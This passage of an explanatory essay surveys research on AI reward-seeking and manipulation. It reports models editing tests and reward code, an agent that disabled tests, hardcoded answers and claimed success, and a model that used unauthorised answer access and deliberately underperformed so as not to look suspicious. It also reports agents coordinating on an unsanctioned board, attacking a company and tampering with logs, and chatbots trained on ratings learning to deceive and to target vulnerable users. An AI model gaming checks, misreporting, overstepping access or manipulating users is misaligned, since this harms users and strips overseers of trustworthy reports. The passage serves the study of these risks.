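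The researchers then trained the model to stop flattering users. This reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it. Adding standard harmlessness training made no significant difference. Anthropic points out that the set-up was artificial because the environments rewarded dishonesty, and the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for its plans. The experiment shows that a model trained to game its tasks can start tampering without being rewarded for tampering, but it doesn't show what goal the model was pursuing. A model that had learned to change any file that kept it from finishing a task might have made the same edits.

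In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat in training also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the cheating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues suggest in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

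Telling the model during training that hacking is allowed partly prevents this. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) warns that common remedies can leave behind bad behaviour that appears only when the context contains a particular cue. Such a model might pass ordinary tests.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model whose goal is to write good code and a model whose goal is to get the grader's approval will write the same code whenever the grader rewards good code. Their written reasoning doesn't reliably distinguish them either, since a belief about the grader can affect what a model does without appearing in its reasoning.

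Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, first tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt. A late version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even ones. It answered 4. But other models recognised such prompts as tests. One chose the user's preference over the grader's because it thought the real grader would reward that, so although it was seeking reward, it gave the same answer as a sincere model would.

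The researchers therefore used further training to change what the models believed. They generated fake documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, about 4,600 for each version of events. Some described an OpenAI grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language. Others described OpenAI's leadership insisting on for-loops, a longer way to do the same thing. No document showed a model acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

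Early attempts with one authority at a time had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A sincere model might likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. To rule this out, the researchers set the grader, G, against a rival authority, D. They trained one copy of the model to believe that G prefers some feature f and D prefers its opposite, and a second copy to believe the reverse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, they define the result as

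grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed D to the same degree would have a gap of −40, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

Differences in percentage points can understate changes near 0 or 100 per cent. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent, for example, makes exceptions ten times rarer. The researchers therefore make most comparisons by subtracting log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate.

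They used three coding-style choices on which a model has little reason to care who is right: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The rival authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The law served as a control because a model writing code would have little reason to think about it.

### What changed as o3 trained

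Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run that built up o3's capabilities, without any safety training. The method required 36 altered copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose between the early and late snapshots against users, leadership and EU law, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents would not explain this pattern, because it should have made later snapshots follow every authority more closely. The researchers also found that longer reasoning, which might have given later snapshots more chance to recall the documents, did not adequately explain the change.

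The increase was clear on short Python exercises and on a test that involved breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma and on longer exercises that the model carried out as an agent. The researchers don't know why. The models may seek reward less in those settings, or they may just recall the fake documents less often.

### Honesty that depends on who is scoring

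Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers next tried honesty. New documents told one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and told the other copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

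| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

The late snapshot's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader favoured completion hardly changed its behaviour. It was evidently able to keep a promise, because learning that the grader favoured honesty made it do so nine times in ten, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task done. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, a copy noted that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, concluded that an honest answer would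 fail the grader's tests, made the promise and then used the tool.

The gap is more reliable than the rates. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break fewer promises than usual, probably because both drew attention to honesty. Further training of this kind may also change a model in unintended ways. But the late snapshot's gap is far too large to dismiss for these reasons, and it should worry anyone who tests honesty by grading it.

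### Does the method measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority every time. For the version trained to please the grader, for instance, the gap between the grader and the user was 81 points on comprehensions.

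On three other evaluations, the version that pleased users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training and the fact that the original model already leaned that way. That is plausible, but it means a small gap alone is poor evidence of reward-seeking. The trend across o3's training is stronger evidence, because the researchers used the same documents at every snapshot, so a bias in the documents can't explain why the gap grew.

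They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Redwood rewarded the models whenever their code passed its tests, without checking how, and both learned to edit the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the stronger reward-seeker. The fake documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned to respond to the grader more broadly as well as to edit tests.

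All the evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from one run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. The snapshots also had not had the safety training that OpenAI gave o3 before releasing it. Because the method needed much adjustment before it worked, a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the method had failed to change the model's beliefs.

### Thinking about the grader

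Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined o3's written reasoning during the same kind of training. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The word comes from role-playing games, where it means a player using knowledge that their character couldn't have.

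Over the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be facing such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training included no alignment tests. On tests of engineering skill that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of test. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. Metagaming rose even on a test where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

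A model can reason about a grader without acting to satisfy it. In one test, the model gave private answers to a survey and then had to send a copy to a safety board that might deny it upgrades. Its metagaming increased over training, but its rate of misbehaviour showed no significant net change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 and found no misaligned answers. Successful reward hacking stayed rare in this training run, so a model can come to reason often about graders without first learning to cheat them.

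Safety training had mixed effects. On the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the late snapshot and the released model. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. On a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Even the first result is hard to interpret, because the model may have changed its motives or only stopped writing about them.

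Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders that its models don't write down. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model, describes a monitor of the network's internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

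In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a reader quotes at length in the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Anthropic's researchers report suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader. The model then earned less reward and did less of what they believed graders encouraged, so the representation affected its behaviour. The effects were mostly on superficial habits of style and presentation, and the representation was less active when people used the model than in the relevant training. Most of the time the model seemed only to represent that it would be graded, though in some cases it appeared to act on that representation.

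An episode in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to dismiss as style. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model pursuing only the highest score would have had no reason to hold back unless it expected to be penalised if caught. This model took into account how its work would look to a person as well as the score.

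### Gaming the task or seeking the verdict

Turner considers nearly everything researchers had observed by December 2025 to be specification gaming, not pursuit of the reward signal itself. He doesn't accept a model's written remarks about reward as proof that it pursues reward, because a model that writes "to get higher reward" may be pursuing reward or may just be using the phrase to mean doing the task well.

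This division is less tidy than Turner suggests. One reader reminded him of a model that, when told to make a function run as fast as possible, overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. Another replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera. By Everitt and colleagues' definitions, overwriting the timer is input tampering, which they class as a special kind of gaming, so both readers had a point. The example doesn't refute Turner's central claim, since the model may have been pursuing only a low reading on the timer.

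Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, on which a model seeks reward to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its actions, even if it never tampers with the scoring. They argue that this is enough to cause two problems. Alignment tests also have graders, so a reward-seeker may pass them by doing what it believes the grader wants, without being aligned. Training it to stop misbehaving may teach it only that graders dislike that behaviour in that setting. Both problems can arise whether or not the model would take a reward without doing the task.

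Their study also supplies a kind of evidence that Turner had said was missing. In December 2025 he wrote that researchers had no experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering, because different motives can produce identical behaviour. Comparing two copies of a model with opposite beliefs is a reasonable way to address that difficulty. But the grader gap doesn't show why a model wants approval. A model that wants to stay in use, which Redwood Research calls a type of "fitness-seeker", would also follow the grader. Choosing quotation marks to please a grader is also much less extreme than the behaviour of Cohen's agent, which defends its reward for a million years.

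The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, comes closer. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working in separate, supposedly isolated environments on a test of hacking skill. They began exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt's summary adds that they had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheat, and that they also tried to tamper with logs.

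Agents that cared only about solving the exercises would have had much less reason to study the scorer. The incident is probably the clearest case so far of AI systems making a long and inventive effort to win a grader's verdict. But it happened once, on one test, and the agents were exchanging ideas, so it can't count as 1,200 independent observations. They were also pursuing an evaluation score, which isn't necessarily used for training.

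### Why everyday use looks different

Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. A programmer who uses Sol almost every day argues that it can't behave this way in general. He says it would be nearly useless if it treated every request as an exam, because it would waste effort looking for answer keys that don't exist. When he asks it how to design a piece of software, it discusses the design.

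The programmer distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from habits trained by past reward. Claude Fable 5 has mannerisms that he suspects an automatic judge once rewarded. He can convince it that they annoy him, and it can explain why they do, but it keeps producing them. A model pursuing his approval would stop. This is close to Turner's picture of a system with many habits and no single goal. The programmer thinks models pursue reward when a situation looks like a graded exercise and mostly don't otherwise.

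Other users see more cheating than he does, especially on long jobs that a model does alone. One of them left a model to work until several hundred tests passed. Hours later it reported success, but it had disabled 15 of the tests after declaring them impossible and written fixed answers into the code for ten more. Supervision may therefore matter as much as whether a task looks graded, but the two are hard to separate because training tasks usually run without a person watching.

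The programmer's experience is good evidence against a model that seeks reward everywhere, but Højmark and colleagues don't claim that one exists. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and most of their results come from coding tasks. The programmer's distinction is also less reassuring for an assistant rewarded for its user's smiles. His conversations about software look nothing like training, but if a camera scores every smile, the assistant is being graded even while its user eats breakfast.

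A small chess experiment also raises doubt about whether the models know they are cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads that it is "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win scores. Astra could access a chess engine, a program that plays far better than people do, and used it in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one, and never disclosed using the engine in its final report.

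Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that required the moves to come from the model's own thinking. Astra read the definition and lost all five games without using the engine. Shorter wordings worked too. With "your own reasoning" in the prompt and no separate definition, Astra used the engine in one game out of ten.

The scoring rule had not changed, so a system that put the score above everything else should have kept using the engine. This supports Turner, as well as Hoang's suggestion that the original prompt was ambiguous to a model trained to use tools. But the definition may instead have changed what Astra predicted the grader would approve, in which case it was pursuing the grader's approval both times. The sample is also small. A model that used the engine in 45 per cent of games would still have about a 5 per cent chance of playing five in a row without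 it. One reader objected that people can't rely on a system that needs exactly the right wording, because they have to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. That is a fair complaint about safety, but a system can misread a request without pursuing reward.

### What would settle it

Turner's prediction fails if ordinary training produces a system that tampers with its reward signal and prefers getting reward without doing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The result would have to appear in a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication. His second prediction can fail only if this one does.

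No result so far meets these conditions. Anthropic's model edited its reward in about 0.14 per cent of trials. Redwood's models learned to edit tests, but only on coding tasks. The Hugging Face agents were working on a single evaluation, and Højmark and colleagues measured responsiveness to a grader without offering the models a reward for no work. If a later model does meet the conditions, Turner's claim about ordinary training will be hard to maintain. Even if none does, systems could still please their graders without touching the scoring, which his test does not cover.

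Detecting those systems requires more experiments like those Højmark and colleagues ran, using released models from several companies and tasks that take hours. To test the programmer's explanation, researchers could take an ordinary request and vary only the signs that somebody will score the result. If the grader gap disappears when those signs are removed, he is right about what triggers it. Researchers could also vary supervision separately to find out whether an unsupervised model cheats even when nothing suggests its work will be scored.

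Researchers would also need to know whether a model values approval for its own sake. Some of the researchers behind the study have proposed testing this by changing the model's beliefs about the grader's power instead of its beliefs about the grader's preferences. If the model loses interest in a grader once it believes that the grader can't affect its future, it was using approval as a means to something else. Turner suggests a way to build a reward optimiser on purpose, which can be used to check any such test. It involves telling a model to maximise its numerical reward, then training it on the answers it gives, with the instruction removed. If a test can't detect reward-seeking in that model, its failure to find any in other models is weak evidence that they don't seek reward.

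Researchers could train one copy of the household assistant to believe that its grader rewards smiles while its user wants frank advice about her health, and another to believe that the grader rewards frank advice while the user wants to smile. The user then mentions chest pains to each copy. If the first tells a joke and the second tells her to call a doctor, both are pursuing what they believe the grader rewards rather than what they believe the user wants.

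## Whether systems trained on people's reactions learn to manipulate people

A model can cheat a set of code tests, but when people supply the reward, it can also affect the people themselves, for example by flattering them or making them lonely. Flattery earns a good rating because people enjoy praise. A model exploits someone when it uses a weakness she already has, such as a craving or a lack of time to check its work. User tampering in the strict sense changes her, so that she would later react differently to the same answer. This effect is the hardest to detect because detecting it requires comparing the same person before and after.

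### Hearts, thumbs and time spent

Developers have trained systems on many kinds of human reaction. In 2018, Natasha Jaques and colleagues used viewers' facial expressions to train a program to draw more pleasing sketches. Recommender systems are usually rewarded for clicks or likes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several signals from chatbot users: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether they continue the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they return the next day.

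Han and colleagues at Meta trained a network to predict which chatbot answers users would mark with a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. About one message in 1,000 receives a heart, often as a warm way to end a conversation. In a live test, each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts. Giving the heart reward a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and three times that weight raised it by 28 per cent, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

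The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it repeatedly ended with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because goodbyes attract hearts. This is specification gaming with some flattery, involving real users. The team had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

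Another team at Meta trained models directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied most of the reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. The team also used real users' behaviour, such as whether they wrote back within ten minutes, to help select training examples. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement in seven-day trials, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4 per cent. These trials don't show whether people were enjoying better conversations or finding it harder to stop.

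### What a chatbot learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on ratings could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Language models also played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. After each round of conversations, a method called KTO made the answers in the best-rated conversations more likely and those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The new version then talked to more users. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, in four settings:

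| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Hearing no mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A harmful choice that the user then enjoyed | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

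The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although most of them went against its safety training. In the political setting it learned to flatter the user. In the therapy setting it exploited a desire the user already had, and in the booking setting it exploited the fact that the user couldn't see that the tool had failed.

The advice setting comes closest to user tampering. The user was undecided about something like trying a cigarette, the chatbot's advice settled the decision, and the pleasant experience improved the user's later ratings. But the conversation ended after two exchanges, so the user could not be studied afterwards, and Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

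They also thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward bad advice, so they varied the share who did. The backgrounds of these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else sensible advice. It still did this when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

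An example with invented ratings shows why so small a group matters. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and sensible advice gets a rating of 0.6 from everyone, while encouragement gets 1 from vulnerable users and 0 from the rest. A chatbot that is always sensible averages 0.6. One that encourages everybody averages 0.02, but one that encourages only the vulnerable averages 0.608. That gain is only 0.008 across all users, but it is 0.4 in each conversation with a vulnerable user, and training adjusts the network conversation by conversation.

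The problem is also hard to find because vulnerable users are rare. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little change after training, and the chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as before.

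Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It improved scores on the standard tests, though, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The second used another model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to steering people away from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

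When the researchers let the chatbot reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the user's own well-being. It was quite often willing to manipulate or deceive people for their supposed benefit, but it rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. This fits Turner's picture of a system that is shaped by reward but does not pursue it, though written reasoning is unreliable evidence. It makes little difference to a vulnerable user whether the chatbot is optimizing for her approval or sincerely recommending whatever earned approval in the past.

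### The GPT-4o update

Real users met a milder version of this in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

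The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model handled its memory of users and fresher data, and each of these other changes had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The effect of the ratings therefore can't be isolated, although OpenAI says that they can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

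OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model appeared to like it. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' positive signals and released it.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same reaction the model had been trained to produce. A model that has learned to flatter people should do well in such a trial. The heart-predicting network at Meta has the same limitation. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but they can't show whether the people who gave the hearts were better off.

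OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with personality, deception and similar issues, even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Models can recognise such tests, however, so these scores may overstate the improvement.

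OpenAI's faulty update clearly flattered people, and it probably exploited existing weaknesses by fuelling anger they already felt. OpenAI has not published measurements of whether those users remained changed after it restored the old version, so the episode is not evidence of user tampering.

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show that users can reward behaviour worse than flattery. *Who's in Charge?* compares ordinary rated conversations with those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and finds that users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average where the user's beliefs about reality had actually become distorted, but they were well below average where the user's value judgements or actions had been distorted.

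One plausible explanation is that people can regret an action or a judgement once they see its results, while a person with a false belief doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. If so, training on these ratings would discourage some harms but encourage those that users can't see. The data have important limits, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

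### Judges who approve more wrong answers

Developers more often train on paid annotators' judgements than on users'. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

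The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The question task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots.

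| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of correct outputs barely rose, but the models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests a judge had time to write. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before RLHF and still made more mistakes.

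The training behind these results was unusual, which weakens them as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut off the passages so early that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so it could reward little besides persuasive argument.

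Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering training with the general reward, using the full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent, about the level expected from guessing, to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the specific-reward version or the full programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

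According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the missing information realistic because hurried people can't check long documents either. That reasonably describes many human judges, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. The corrected experiment suggests that a model will learn to answer correctly when it can and when the reward can detect correct answers. The original experiment still shows what may happen on tasks where neither condition holds.

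The judges did not change in either case. The models took advantage of the judges' haste and the shortcuts they already used, so this is exploitation. It would become user tampering if months of reading such arguments made the judges worse at recognising bad ones, which a study of single verdicts can't measure.

### Recommenders that reshape their audience

Russell has proposed that recommender systems rewarded for clicks may act on the incentive that Everitt and colleagues describe, by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. This would be user tampering in the strict sense, because the system gets the extra reward only if the user changes.

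Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested the idea on five simulated users. At each of 30 steps, the system recommended a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a centrist or a right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side gradually raised users' chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75.

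The system used Q-learning to maximise its clicks over the whole session. It typically spent the first quarter of the session finding out which way a user leaned. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts, even though these users rarely clicked on such posts. Once the posts had polarised the users, the system could get clicks more reliably by showing them posts from their own side. It used the same strategy on every user except the centrist.

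A simplified calculation shows why this strategy increased clicks. If her tastes stayed the same, the strongly left-wing user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing posts. Suppose instead that seeing ten right-wing posts is enough to raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to its maximum. She would click on about one of those ten and 15 of the 20 left-wing posts that follow, for a total of 16. The system would still get more clicks than by showing only left-wing posts even if it needed 16 right-wing posts to polarise her.

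By the strict definition, this is user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a precise test. A system exploits user tampering if it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations left preferences unchanged. Their result, however, comes from a very small invented environment. They built the polarising effect into it, based on studies of real social media users, and chose a form of Q-learning that is certain to find the best policy eventually. They show that a standard algorithm will change people if it has a way to do so that increases its reward, but they do not show that real platforms contain such a way.

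They also dispute the classification used here. They see the reward function as the fixed rule that turns clicks into points and the user as part of the environment, so they call the problem "transition tampering". The label matters in practice because several remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the reward function is uninformative. A user's interests can't meet that assumption, since a recommender relies on them to predict her clicks.

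Field studies have since tested parts of the hypothesis. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking showed people more emotional and hostile political posts, and people did not prefer the political posts it selected. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days. Increasing or decreasing the hostile content people saw shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

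Together these studies suggest that what people engage with can differ from what they say they want, and that the order of posts in a feed can change readers slightly. They don't show that a platform's algorithm chose divisive posts *because* changed readers would click more later. It could equally have chosen them because people clicked on them immediately. In that case, the algorithm would be exploiting readers and changing them only as a side effect.

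### How much simulated users can prove

A fair objection to the study by Williams and colleagues is that it showed one language model learning to please another. The simulated users were mostly copies of the model being trained, though the researchers used a different model for the advice setting because the first wasn't realistic enough. A real person with an addiction might reward encouragement one night and delete the app the next day. Friends, a doctor and memories of the previous week could also affect that person's response, whereas a simulated user has only a paragraph of background.

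Williams and colleagues answer that their simulation needs to be right only about a small minority, since the chatbot learned to target 2 per cent of users. This is a good answer, because at least one person in 50 very probably rewards a chatbot for bad advice at some point. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people. Researchers including Carroll, who helped to lead the simulation, have since made that evidence much weaker.

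Real feedback is also much scarcer. The simulated users could react to every conversation, but users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to one message in 1,000. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and give hearts at that rate, a million messages contain about 20 hearts from them, which is very little to learn from. A billion messages contain about 20,000 hearts from them. A service with 500 million weekly users would reach a billion messages in a week if each user sent two. Scarcity therefore protects the users of small services more than those of large ones. It wouldn't protect the household assistant's user at all, because the camera scores her face every second.

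A better reason to doubt that current chatbots have learned user tampering in the strict sense is that a thumbs-up rewards only the answer or conversation it follows. To learn to change someone over several weeks, a system needs training that credits a conversation for ratings given weeks later. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. Systems trained on immediate reactions should therefore tend towards flattery and exploitation, as the deployed cases did. The lasting shifts in moral judgement after brief chatbot conversations suggest that these systems may still change people by accident.

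Newer models could do better or worse in the simulation. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. A more capable model may have stronger safety training, but it can also infer more about a user from a few sentences.

### A trial that could find user tampering

Settling the question would require a study that runs for several months with real people and rewards the chatbot for what its users do later. Williams and colleagues point out that such a study would be expensive and, for topics like drug use, hard to justify ethically. A trial could instead cover a low-stakes topic, such as taste in films, with adults who give informed consent. Its measurements could follow those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which recorded the AI's manipulative behaviour separately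 from its effects on the beliefs and decisions of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Participants would first rate a fixed set of answers, some frank and some flattering. They would rate the same answers again after talking to a chatbot for three months, and once more six months after losing access to it. If their ratings of the chatbot keep rising but their ratings of the fixed answers stay the same, the chatbot has learned to please them without changing their standards. If the chatbot's ratings rise mainly among people who were lonely or easily led beforehand, exploitation is the more likely explanation. If participants' ratings of the fixed answers shift and the shift is still present six months after they lose access, their standards have undergone a lasting change.

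People also change for other reasons, so the trial needs a comparison group, which could be modeled on Kasirzadeh and Evans's test. In the main group, the training program would score each conversation by the ratings the same person gives in later weeks. In the comparison group, it would use later ratings from similar people who had never used the chatbot before. The comparison group's chatbot could still learn what people like, but changing them would not increase its reward.

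The trial would have to be large. If 2 per cent of people are vulnerable, a group of 10,000 contains about 200 of them, roughly enough to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of them who are lastingly changed. Companies that already test chatbots on millions of users could recruit that many volunteers. They would need to follow the volunteers for much longer than seven days.

Comparing the two groups would identify the cause of any shift. If both groups shift equally, the changes are a side effect of talking to a chatbot that people like. If the shift is larger in the group whose own later ratings trained the chatbot, the chatbot has learned to change people because they rate it more highly once they have changed. Even a clear shift wouldn't show that the chatbot had harmed anyone, since a person's taste in films can change for the better. Judging harm requires some standard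 of legitimate influence.

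## Whether the remedies work when they are built

When Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations from their chatbot's training, it learned a subtler way to mislead simulated users about bookings. A filter works only if it detects every harmful act. Other researchers have built remedies that don't need to detect tampering, because they change how training credits actions or limit how far a system may stray from familiar behaviour. They have tested these mostly in small simulated worlds, where they can compare an agent's score with what it achieved.

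### Blocks that hold the score

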